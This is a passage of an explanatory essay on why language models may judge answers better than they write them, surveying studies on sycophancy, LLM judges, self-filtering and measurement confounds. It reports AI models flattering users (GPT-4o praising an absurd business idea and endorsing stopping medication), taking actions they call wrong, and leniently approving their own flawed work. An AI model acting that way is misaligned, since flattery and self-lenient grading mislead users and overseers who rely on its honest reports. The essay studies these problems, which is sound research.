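# Why a language model's evaluations might outpace its generations

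## What is being compared, and the explanations on offer

A language model is a computer program that can both write text and judge it, but it does not always do both equally well. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a plan for a café that must sell 900 coffees a day to cover its rent, in a village of 400 people. The chatbot calls the plan inspired and urges the user to sign the lease. Someone then pastes the plan and the reply into a new conversation with the same model and asks whether the reply is honest. The model answers that it is not, because the reply flatters the user and doesn't mention that the village has too few people to buy that many coffees. Here the model's evaluation (its verdict on a given answer, text or action) was better than its generation (an answer, text or action of its own). The generation-evaluation gap, or the gap, is the amount by which a model's evaluations are better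 than its generations on the same items. Much of the literature calls this the "generation-verification gap".

The café is invented, but real models have flattered users in similar ways. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an update that made its GPT-4o model markedly more sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users and praise them. Willison (2025) relayed a Reddit user's report that ChatGPT had called a deliberately absurd business idea genius and recommended putting $30,000 into it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds a report that ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it, but later models still praise users too much. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies on moral-reasoning tasks and 67.7% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. Claude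 Sonnet 4.6's rate on economics questions was 1.3%.

Models can also recognise flattery. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave four models unlabelled replies to people's conflicts, written to range from critical to fawning. The models' sycophancy ratings rose with the intended level. When ten models later wrote their own replies to twenty real conflicts, those from Doubao Seed 1.8, one of the four judges, were among the most sycophantic. This suggests that a model may produce flattery it can recognise, though a reply written to be fawning is easier to spot than the milder flattery of an ordinary one.

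Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, ran a tighter comparison. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered and found a rival answer from another model. In one condition, a user presented the rival answer as a rebuttal. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and picked one. GPT-4.1 abandoned a correct original answer 23.5% of the time under rebuttal and 13.4% of the time as a judge. Seven of the eight models gave way more often in conversation, while GPT-4o mini gave way more often as a judge.

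### How a model writes and how it judges

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the model as a large neural network that takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. In the book's example, simplified to four candidate words, "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reply of 300 tokens therefore takes 300 draws, each depending on all the earlier ones. Once a reply has opened with "What a fantastic idea", a sober second sentence becomes less likely.

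Developers can reduce the randomness. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. Jurafsky and Martin note that this text tends to be generic and repetitive, which is why most systems sample instead. But sampling can produce strange sentences, because there are so many odd tokens that one gets picked fairly often, even though each is improbable. A common compromise is to lower a setting called "temperature", which shifts probability towards the more likely tokens. Setting it to 0.5 in the example raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

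Evaluation uses the same network. The prompt now contains the café plan, the reply and a question such as "Is this reply honest?", and the verdict is whichever of "yes" or "no" the network gives the higher probability as the next token. A verdict can also be a score or a choice between two candidate replies. Many current models write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, so evaluation can also involve sampling hundreds of tokens. Even then, the model does not have to produce the text it is judging, and the verdict itself is only a word or a number. The gap is therefore between two uses of one network, and any explanation has to account for why changing the prompt makes such a difference.

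Two stages of training shape both uses. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the correct token more probable. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. The company trains the base model on examples of ideal responses, then has it write its own, rates them with a mixture of reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. An April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to that mixture. OpenAI concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's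 changes together had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

### Five explanations

The judging question may be easier to answer. A model that knows nothing about a stranger's birthday has one chance in 365 of producing the right date, but one chance in two of correctly judging whether a given date is right, if true and false dates come up equally often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) builds a theorem on this kind of asymmetry. Under its assumptions, a base model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying statements as valid or invalid. The paper reasons that producing a valid answer implicitly requires deciding whether each candidate is valid. The theorem's classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. That label may differ from the model's answer to a yes-or-no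 prompt, so the theorem supports this explanation but doesn't settle it.

Sampling may add errors. A model can give most of its probability to honest replies and still occasionally draw a flattering one, and one bad token can make later tokens go wrong too. If one token in a thousand is drawn badly, about a quarter of 300-token replies contain at least one such error, while a one-token verdict has a one-in-a-thousand chance of one.

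Checking an answer may be easier to learn than producing one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an experiment on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the task of finding a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. A small model trained to check routes could accurately tell correct ones from incorrect ones, but it could not generate a single correct route, even for the networks it had trained on.

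Or the cause may lie in the training text, which is full of criticism: product reviews, referee reports, arguments on forums, advice columns. A model that has read thousands of dissections of bad business plans, and far fewer honest letters to hopeful founders, might well learn to dissect better than it learns to write the letter. Training text can certainly move the two abilities in different directions. Jurafsky and Martin report that filtering toxic material out of the training data makes a model somewhat less toxic and also worse at detecting toxicity. (The missing text in that case is the toxic writing itself rather than criticism of it, so the parallel is loose.)

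Finally, post-training may change a model's behaviour without much changing its judgement. Training on users' thumbs-up ratings, for example, rewards agreeable replies but does not directly reward the model for judging such replies to be honest. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) finds that a model can call an action wrong and still take it, and that whether it does so depends on how it was post-trained.

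All five explanations could apply to the café reply at once. Judging whether the reply is honest means choosing between two answers, while writing it means choosing among countless possible replies. An early gushing token may have set the tone for the rest. Spotting a missing number may take less learning than writing tactful bad news, and the web may hold more examples of it. User feedback may also have tilted the model towards praise. Finding out how much of the gap each cause accounts for means removing them one at a time and seeing how much remains.

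The two explanations most easily confused are an easier question and a simpler rule. If a question is easier, even a model that has learned nothing scores higher on it, as in the birthday example. A simpler rule doesn't raise that score and only reduces how much training a model needs to beat it.

The gap between evaluation and generation is sometimes reversed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes the recurring finding in the literature as verification being easier than generation, but cites a contrary result from software testing. Models were better at writing test oracles, the part of a test that determines whether a program's output is correct, than at classifying which oracles were right. An explanation that implies every model must judge better than it writes on every task is therefore too strong.

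### Where judgements of value fit

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates at least three gaps that researchers call by one name. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. For example, a model may fail to name the capital of France and still confirm that it is Paris. Researchers can score both abilities objectively and trace them to particular sentences in the training data, which allowed Davidson and colleagues to study the gap by teaching models invented facts. A computational gap arises where finding a solution takes far more work than checking one, as with the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Researchers can still score these tasks objectively, but the skill draws on training text too scattered to trace easily. An aesthetic gap is like that of a reader who can recognise great prose but not write it. There is no objective score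 for prose quality, and the sources in the training data are presumably even more scattered.

Honesty and harm do not fit neatly into any one of these categories. The verdict on the café reply is partly factual (how many people live in the village) and partly computational (whether the sums work). It also depends on how much encouragement is too much, which looks more like an aesthetic question but may be easier to score than beauty. Yu and Rau also showed replies from their five levels to about a thousand people, whose ratings of sycophancy rose from the critical replies to the fawning ones. People seem to agree on flattery well enough to provide a standard for scoring it, though a rougher one than a list of capitals.

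The natural explanation for all three kinds of gap is that the model can't write a good answer, but this is doubtful for the café. A model that can list the plan's faults when asked for a verdict already has most of an honest reply. Its failure seems to reflect its tendencies more than its abilities, which makes post-training a more plausible explanation for value-laden tasks than for geography. Ability may still be the limit in some value-laden tasks. Advice that avoids harm can depend on foreseeing a drug interaction or a legal consequence, and a model may recognise the danger when someone points it out but be unable to anticipate it unprompted.

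### Why the cause matters

Developers increasingly use models' verdicts to train models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys schemes in which a model generates training data, evaluates and filters it, trains on what remains and repeats the cycle, without continuous human supervision. A simple version draws ten replies to each prompt, keeps the one that the model itself scores highest, and trains the model to write more like it. This works only while the model judges replies better than it writes them. Once its writing catches up, training on its verdicts no longer improves it. If the model both writes flattering replies and scores them highly, each round makes its replies more flattering.

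How much a model can improve by training on its own verdicts depends on why its evaluations are better than its generations, so a developer cannot infer it from the size of the gap. Coin-toss verdicts on birthdays are right half the time, far more often than guessed dates, but they cannot help pick the true date out of ten candidates. If the gap comes from random sampling, self-training can teach the model to do reliably what it already does most of the time, and then the gains run out. If checking is simpler to learn than writing, the gains could continue for longer, at least on problems of that type. If the advantage comes from reviews and criticism in the training text, it should be largest on subjects that people have reviewed and criticised at length. And if post-training distorted the model's behaviour but not its judgement, the model's verdicts could help correct the behaviour, provided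 that later training does not distort the verdicts too. The developer could also change what post-training rewards.

It makes sense to start with the tests that take the least work. The first step is to score generations and evaluations on the same items, to check that there is a gap to explain. The next two tests need no retraining. One equalizes the chance of a lucky answer across the two tasks, and the other removes randomness from generation. Either might shrink the gap considerably, and any part that disappears needs no further explanation. Explaining the rest requires experiments on training, to test whether a model needs to learn less to judge answers than to write them, whether the gap varies with the training text, and whether it appears or widens between a base model and its post-trained version. The last step is to repeat the whole series on larger models, because the main cause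 of the gap in a small model may matter less in a large one.

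## Measuring the gap before explaining it

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of trivia questions correctly. A researcher then shows it one proposed answer to each question, half of them right and half wrong, and its yes-or-no verdicts are correct 75% of the time. These scores aren't directly comparable, because random guessing would score 50% on the verdicts and almost nothing on the open questions. If the model reliably judges a share k of the answers and guesses on the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/2, so a score of 75% means that k is 50%. The model's raw score is 15 points higher for judging than for answering, but after this correction for guessing it looks ten points worse at judging.

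### Making verdict scores meaningful

Real models lean towards approval when they judge answers, rather than guessing evenly. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a group at the National University of Singapore had 14 models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in all eleven judges tested. On average, the share of answers each judge called correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct.

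A judge's accuracy can depend heavily on how many of the answers it judges are correct. If AICET's judge approves exactly 96% of correct answers and rejects exactly 25% of wrong ones, its verdicts are right 89% of the time when nine in ten answers are correct, about 60% when half are, and 32% when only one in ten is. A better measure is the share of correct answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves, here 96 − 75 = 21 points. A judge that flips a coin or approves everything scores zero, and a perfect judge scores 100. When right and wrong answers are equally common, this measure equals the k of the trivia example. Calculating it requires knowing how many correct answers and how many wrong answers the judge approved and rejected. *LUMOS* (2026) reports its models' verdicts this way.

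The measured gap also depends on whose answers the model judges. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) had models answer 905 trivia questions and judge one another's answers. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly. Its verdicts were also right 88% of the time on GPT-3.5's answers, but only 64% of the time on those of Vicuna-13b, a much weaker model. GPT-4 therefore had no gap when judging GPT-3.5 and a reversed gap of 24 points when judging Vicuna-13b. PaLM-2, an older Google model, answered 66% of the questions correctly and was right in 70% of its verdicts.

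Someone other than the model must decide which answers are correct, because models mark their own work too leniently. Oh and colleagues checked every answer by hand against a reference list. In *RefusalBench* (2025), models checked test questions and passages that they or other models had altered to introduce flaws such as contradictions. They passed 91.0% of their own work and 82.1% of other models' work. Similar leniency in marking answers would raise a model's generation score and make the gap look smaller.

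### The gain from filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, drew 128 answers to each question from a model, had the same model judge each one, and threw out those it scored below a cut-off. They define the gap as the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. Both figures are shares of correct answers, so they can be subtracted without comparing answers with verdicts.

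By this measure, a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. For each question, they divide the gain from filtering by the room for improvement, which is 100% minus the model's original accuracy on that question. They then average the results over all the questions.

Here is a small invented example, in which a model answers each of two questions ten times and keeps the answers that it approves.

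| | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before filtering | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 60% |
| Correct answers approved | 8 of 8 | 3 of 4 | |
| Wrong answers approved | 0 of 2 | 3 of 6 | |
| Correct after filtering | 8 of 8 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 75% |
| Gap | 20 points | 10 points | 15 points |
| Room for improvement | 20 points | 60 points | 40 points |
| Relative gap | 100% | 17% | 58% |

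The scores are again 60% and 75%, but this time the 15-point difference is a real improvement in the answers. The relative gap is 58% rather than 37.5% (15/40) because it is calculated separately for each question and then averaged. This gives full weight to question A, where the model removed every error, even though there were only two.

Measuring the gap by how much filtering improves accuracy can give the opposite result from comparing the model's accuracy at judging and answering. Suppose a model answers one question 100 times and is right 90 times. As a judge, it approves 72 of the 90 correct answers and 2 of the 10 wrong ones. So 80% of its verdicts are right, compared with 90% of its answers. Yet 72 of the 74 answers it keeps are correct, so filtering raises accuracy from 90% to 97%. The judge is too strict, but rejecting some correct answers does little harm when many remain.

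The café from the previous section shows the opposite problem. If all ten of the model's replies to the owner are flattering, the model can correctly reject every one, but filtering still can't produce an honest reply because there isn't one to keep. Song and colleagues make a related point about greedy decoding, which gives the same answer every time and so leaves nothing to choose between. Filtering measures how much a model's verdicts could improve its current output, which is what a developer planning self-training needs to know. To find out whether a model can recognise a fault that appears in all its own answers, a researcher has to compare its generations directly with its verdicts on a mixture of good and bad answers.

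One prompt per role is not enough, whichever method the researcher uses. Song and colleagues tried several ways of asking for a verdict, including scoring an answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" and having the model reason in writing before giving a yes or no. For a Qwen-2 model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion weights, the probability method gave a gap of 5.3 points and written reasoning gave 1.3. The generation prompt can also distort the measurement. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized models on their own filtered answers, accuracy rose by more than the gap, because the models had also learned to put their answers in the required format. The models' earlier scores had understated how often they could find the answer, and a generation score that is too low can be mistaken for a gap.

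### Where the gap is missing or reversed

Several studies have challenged the idea that models generally judge better than they generate. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. Crowd workers decided whether the models' own answers were acceptable, and the models also had to pick the right answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model was better than humans at writing answers but worse at picking them. This doesn't rule out that models judge better than they generate, because a model can be worse than people at picking answers and still be better at picking them than at writing them.

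West and colleagues also showed that GPT-4's score at picking the right answer depends heavily on the wrong options. It picked the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives summarised other articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. With three wrong options, random picking would have scored 25%. GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries itself, from altered versions of the article, and may have preferred its own style to that of the human-written summary. In other tasks, GPT-4 had to follow exact rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence with given words in the third, seventh and tenth places. It was often better at checking these sentences than at writing them.

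Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared the two roles more evenly. They drew several answers to each question from a model and scored a random one to measure generation. To measure evaluation, they had the model pick the best of the same answers and scored its choice. Both scores have the same possible range, and a model that picked at random would get the same score on both, on average. The method is close to Song and colleagues', except that the model keeps only one answer instead of every answer above a cut-off. The tasks were school maths, trivia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and following instructions.

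In 54 of 56 comparisons, the models were not reliably better at choosing than at answering. The two exceptions were gains of 3.2 and 2.1 points on trivia. Giving the models more examples to learn from, or examples with written reasoning, made little difference. But real gains could still have gone undetected, especially for models with little room to improve. GPT-4 Turbo scored 93.6% on the maths questions when answering and 94.3% when choosing, a gain of only 0.7 points but about a ninth fewer errors. The strongest models made small gains on nearly every task. Choosing became much easier when Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong trivia answers with correct answers to other questions, as it had for GPT-4 with unrelated summaries.

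Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had two models answer questions about a supplied passage and then judge their own answers. On three of four datasets, the answers were right more often than the verdicts. The exception was a dataset whose questions require several steps of reasoning. If a model approved all its answers, its verdicts would be right exactly as often as its answers, so on the other three datasets the models would have scored higher as judges by approving everything. They might still have improved their output by filtering it, because a judge can reject many good answers and still be useful, like the strict judge in the example above.

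Filtering helps very little with trivia. Song and colleagues tested four Qwen-2 models on questions people had typed into Google. The largest answered 41% correctly, but filtering raised no model's accuracy by as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, and that checking adds little. This doesn't rule out the factual gap that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which a model recognises an answer it can't recall, because filtering can't select a right answer that never appears among the model's own attempts.

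Oh and colleagues' data offer a rough test of recognition. On questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, it approved 78% of other models' correct answers. PaLM-2 approved 89% in the same test, but it also approved 84% of other models' wrong answers on questions it had answered correctly, so it was apparently approving nearly everything. GPT-4 approved only 20% of wrong answers on questions it had answered correctly. It may well have recognised some facts it had failed to recall, though there were only 45 such cases, and it probably approved wrong answers more often on questions it couldn't answer.

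The gap can also be missing where checking looks much easier than solving. Checking a finished Sudoku grid means looking for repeated numbers, which takes less work than filling it in. When Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on four-by-four puzzles, filtering raised the largest model's accuracy from 9% to 26% but did almost nothing for the three smaller ones. The smaller models seem to have lacked the skill needed for even this easy check.

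Other recent results point the opposite way. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on choosing suitable wording and on logic puzzles, and a smaller group on questions containing false assumptions. Many of the models judged responses considerably better than they produced them. The difference was largest for the false assumptions, but the judges' prompt stated the false assumption, while the models writing responses had to notice it themselves. In the logic puzzles, writers had to supply a missing word, while judges answered "true" or "false", which is easier to guess. In the wording task, both roles chose between two options, so guessing can't explain a difference there.

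An explanation of the gap has to predict when the gap should disappear or reverse. The idea that checking is easier than doing can't explain the smaller models' results on Sudoku unless it also covers how a model learns to check. An explanation based on missing knowledge has to distinguish facts that a model can recognise from facts that it doesn't know at all. Before explaining a reversed gap, researchers should check whether the judge was too strict or the wrong answers were unusually convincing.

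### Choosing a standard for judgements of value

Trivia answers can be checked against a list, but someone has to decide what counts as an honest reply to the café owner. One option is to have human raters read a model's replies to a hundred business plans and mark each one as honest or not, which would give a generation score. The model would then judge a mixture of honest and flattering replies, and its verdicts would be checked against the raters' marks. If the verdicts matched the marks well but the model's own replies were still flattering, there would be a gap by human standards.

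OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings came from the users who received the praise. Raters with no stake in what is being praised should be less easily swayed. Even then, their ratings show only what people think of a reply, and people can be wrong about what is harmful or fair. When raters are evenly split, neither verdict is clearly mistaken, so it makes sense to report those replies separately.

A written rule can help everyone look for the same things. Several developers publish specifications, documents that set out how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned three of these into 2,360 test prompts and checked whether the replies of 16 models followed the rules. Some rules are easy to apply, such as OpenAI's rule that refusals should usually be a single sentence and never preachy. In one example, all the judges agreed on which models had followed it.

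Other rules are harder to apply. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm required the model to try to prevent it, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When models gave instructions for CPR, the judges followed the rule's wording and marked the replies as violations, but Ahmed and colleagues thought the replies served its purpose. Rules can also conflict, and *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for finding conflicts in published specifications. If one rule requires what another forbids, every reply breaks one of them. Checking replies and verdicts against a written rule can show whether both follow it, but not whether the rule is a good one.

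Ahmed and colleagues used language models as the judges in *SpecEval*. When each developer's model judged its own replies by that developer's rules, Anthropic's model approved 82%, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures are a poor measure of how often the models break the rules in ordinary use, because the researchers selected prompts to produce a range of good and bad replies. The models did reject many of their own replies, but as the CPR example shows, a rejected reply is not always a bad one. People would have to apply the rules for them to serve as an independent standard.

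The easiest standard to apply is the model's own opinion. A researcher can ask a model whether flattering a café owner is wrong, then check whether it does so anyway. This can reveal the kind of inconsistency Reblitz-Richardson found in models that took actions they had called wrong. But a model that flatters everyone and judges flattery acceptable would get a perfect score, because the test assumes the model's verdicts are correct. The test therefore can't show that those verdicts are better than the model's conduct.

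Human marks and the model's own verdicts are therefore most useful together. If independent readers and the model both rate the café reply as dishonest, the model has detected a fault in its own writing, and there is a gap to explain. If the readers rate it as dishonest but the model rates it as honest, the model has failed at both evaluation and generation. If only the model rates a reply as dishonest, its evaluation may just be too harsh.

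## Making the two questions equally easy

When a model judges better than it writes, the judge may have had the easier question. The café judge had up to four advantages. It only had to say yes or no, while the writer had to choose among countless replies. It had a finished reply to look at. The question "Is this reply honest?" told it what to look for, while the writer's prompt didn't mention honesty. It may also have written down its reasoning before giving a verdict, while the writer answered straight away. To find out how much each advantage matters, a researcher can give it to the writer too, or take it away from the judge, and measure the gap again.

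### Fewer possible answers

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same questions in three formats. In the picking format, the model chose from all the options. In the checking format, it saw one option at a time and judged it true or false, and it got credit for a question only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one. In the writing format, it answered without seeing any options. Guessing rarely gets credit in the checking format. With ten options, a model that tossed a coin for each would judge all ten correctly on about one question in a thousand.

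Picking the right answer was much easier than writing one, but checking an answer was about as hard as writing one. On difficult maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 50% when checking and about 52% when writing. Smaller models tended to be worse at checking. On these questions, the judge's advantage disappeared once it could no longer guess or compare the options. Although the totals were similar, the questions the model passed when checking were often not the ones it answered correctly when writing. Agreement between the checking results and the true marks for its written answers was only 0.43, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

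Besides allowing lucky guesses, a list of options can also contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 83% on a version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, where guessing would score 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, it scored 41%. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when some nitrogen expands. Nine of the options end in "J/K" and the right one is a plain 0. Without the options, Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 J/K. The usual correction for guessing assumes that all the options look equally plausible, so it can't account for clues like this.

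Using the model's own answers as the options makes such clues less likely. Jiang and colleagues did this in the matched comparison from the previous section and found almost no reliable advantage for choosing over answering. On TruthfulQA, the closest of their tests to a test of honesty, five Llama models' scores changed by between −4.7 and +2.1 points when the models chose among their own answers.

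The researcher can also narrow the writer's options. Instead of asking for a reply to the café owner, they could supply one honest reply and one flattering reply and ask which to send. A later section uses a shared set of options like this for both judging and acting.

The number of possible answers matters less than the share that are right. A model asked for an odd number has endless whole numbers to choose from, but half of them are right. In an example from Chandak and colleagues, producing two networks that differ in structure is easy, because one can have an extra link, but telling whether two large, tangled networks differ can take a lot of work. The café owner's question also has thousands of good answers, since there are many ways to say that the village is too small. The number of answers the writer can choose from is therefore a weaker explanation for the café question than for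 a question about a birthday, which has only one right answer.

### The is-it-valid inequality

In full, the theorem that Kalai and colleagues proved for base models is:

generative error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

The terms have these meanings:

- **Generative error** is the probability that a text the model produces is wrong.
- **Classification error** is the share of mistakes on an "is it valid?" test. Half the test items are valid texts from the training data, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are wrong texts picked at random. The classifier calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
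- **|V|** and **|E|** are the numbers of valid and wrong texts, counting only plausible ones.
- **δ** (delta) measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the classifier accepts texts from the training data and how often it accepts texts that the model produces.

Suppose the classification error on birthdays is 0.2. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or about 0.003. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. If δ is zero, the generative error is at least 0.4 − 0.003 = 0.397.

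A model that fits these numbers gives the correct birthday a probability of 1 for 60% of people, and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for the other 40%. Because 1/365 is just below the cut-off of 1/364, the classifier rejects every date for the 40%, including the true one. It therefore misclassifies half the test items about those people, which gives a classification error of 0.2. When the model has to produce dates, it gets nearly all of that 40% wrong.

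The general proof works the same way. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a tenth of all the wrong texts. Each of these has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces them at least a tenth of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects a fifth of the valid training texts. If δ is zero, a fifth of the model's output also falls below the cut-off. Valid texts below the cut-off make up at most |V|/|E| of the output, which is very little because there are few of them and each has a low probability, so nearly all of that fifth must be errors. The generative error is therefore at least about 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. The classification error is the average of the two rates, 0.15, because each kind of text makes up half the test.

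The factor of 2 has the same effect here as the correction for guessing in the previous section. A judge that scores 80% on equal numbers of right and wrong dates may know only 60% of the birthdays. If the same model produces the right date 60% of the time, there is no gap left to explain. Another cause is needed only if its generative error is above 40%.

Kalai and colleagues also consider a generator that chooses from a short list. If each question has C options and one is right, the factor of 2 becomes 2 × (1 − 1/C), and the classification error becomes the lowest that any classifier of this type could achieve. The factor is 1.5 for four options and 1 for two, so with two options the theorem gives no reason to expect more errors from the generator than from the classifier.

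The inequality is less informative about post-trained models. If the model in the example learned to say "I don't know" about the 40% of people whose birthdays it doesn't know, it would make no errors. δ would rise to 0.4, and the inequality would no longer set a minimum error rate.

A more serious limit is that the theorem's classifier uses the model's probabilities rather than its verdicts. A text's probability depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is right. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". Both may be correct answers to a medical question, and a good judge should then approve both, but a model is much more likely to write the first.

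*RankAlign* (2025) describes a way to compare the two kinds of classifier directly, by scoring the same candidate answer twice. One score is how likely the model is to write the answer, and the other is how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the answer is correct. Rodriguez and colleagues used both scores on fixed sets of right and wrong answers. The table shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong one (chance is 50%). The middle column adjusts for common wording, using how likely the model is to write the same text either with no question or when asked for a wrong answer. It shows the better of the two adjusted results.

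| Task | Probability of writing the answer | Adjusted for common wording | Verdict when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions (Gemma 2 9B) | 57.5% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| Writing Python code (Gemma 4 31B) | 65.7% | 72.9% | 90.8% |
| Naming an example of a category (Gemma 2 9B) | 66.9% | 81.2% | 94.9% |

On the instructions task, the adjustment removed all of the verdicts' advantage, so common wording could explain it. On the other two tasks, the verdicts still had a large advantage. The inequality can therefore explain the part of a gap that comes from guessing, but it can't predict how accurate a model's verdicts will be when someone asks for them.

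These figures probably exaggerate the usual difference. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which judging was stronger, and they capitalized the variable names in the correct Python solutions to make those solutions less likely. They also gave the judge extra help in its prompts, showing the category judge four solved examples and telling the instruction judge to reject any reply that broke even one instruction.

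### A text to inspect, a criterion and time to think

A finished text can contain something the model lacks when writing, such as a fact it can recognise but not recall. Davidson and colleagues note that psychologists have long treated recall and recognition as partly separate abilities.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, found a large advantage of this kind in historical writing. They asked models to answer questions as a particular sort of person from the past, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s. They then showed each model its own answers that had earned less than half marks, each beside a real answer from the period. Every reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering) preferred the real answer between 71% and 84% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

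Underwood and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have shifted the balance from writing towards judging, or that period prose may be much easier to criticise than to produce. But the format may explain much of the result. The judge always saw two texts, one of which was right. It may also have spotted which text was machine-written without knowing much about the period. A separate classifier scored prose for how closely it resembled human writing, and every general-purpose model tested without extra training on period text got less than 30 out of 100. Selecting only weak answers also guaranteed that the writer would do badly on these questions.

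The researcher can show the writer its own draft and let it revise. If the revision fixes the faults that the model finds as a judge, the writer mainly lacked a text to inspect. The researcher can also reduce the judge's advantage by showing it only the model's reply, without a better one for comparison, as was already the case for the café judge. Even then, the judge doesn't have to deal with the errors that build up as a long text is written (see the next section).

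A prompt that names the criterion can help just as much. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that judges worked best when the prompt gave detailed criteria or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Extra guidance, such as examples of how to judge, improved most models with at least 14 billion weights, but most smaller ones couldn't use it.

The writer's prompt can include the same criterion. For the café, the writer should be tested with both "Reply to this owner" and "Reply honestly to this owner, and mention any fact that would sink the plan", and the judge with both "Is this a good reply?" and "Is this reply honest and does it mention any fact that would sink the plan?" Testing all four prompts shows how much the criterion helps each role. If the writer stops flattering when told to be honest, it was already able to write an honest reply. That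 wouldn't excuse the original reply, because a café owner shouldn't have to ask for honesty. It also wouldn't show why the model flatters when nobody mentions honesty, which post-training could still cause.

A model can reason for longer in one role than in the other even when nobody intends it. Chandak and colleagues found that all the models they compared wrote longer responses to multiple-choice questions than to the same questions without options. The models usually tried to solve the problem first. If their answer wasn't among the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one.

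The extra reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a right one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out the word and correctly finds one. If a judge could spell out the word and a writer had to answer at once, the judge would look better at counting letters even if judging were no easier than writing. Researchers can avoid this by allowing reasoning in both roles or in neither, with the same length limit. They should also record how much the model writes in each role, because it may use more of the limit in one than in the other.

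### How much of the gap remains

Sieker and Zarrieß used the same underlying items for both roles in the three language tasks described earlier. The formats were very different in one task and similar in another, so the results show how much format matters.

The formats differed most in the task about false assumptions. In an example from the paper, someone asks how old the current king of France is, and a good reply points out that France has no king. The test itself used German prompts on political subjects. Writers replied freely, while judges, whose prompt stated the false assumption, only had to label a reply as accepting the assumption, not accepting it, or unclear.

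This test covered only three models, on two sets of prompts. The last column of the table gives the judge's score corrected for guessing, assuming that the model is equally likely to pick any of the three labels when it guesses.

| Prompts and model | Writer | Judge | Judge, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios: Mistral-7B | 2% | 33% | 0% |
| Scenarios: Llama 8B | 16% | 44% | 16% |
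| Scenarios: GPT-4o | 84% | 78% | 67% |
| Claims: Mistral-7B | 10% | 38% | 7% |
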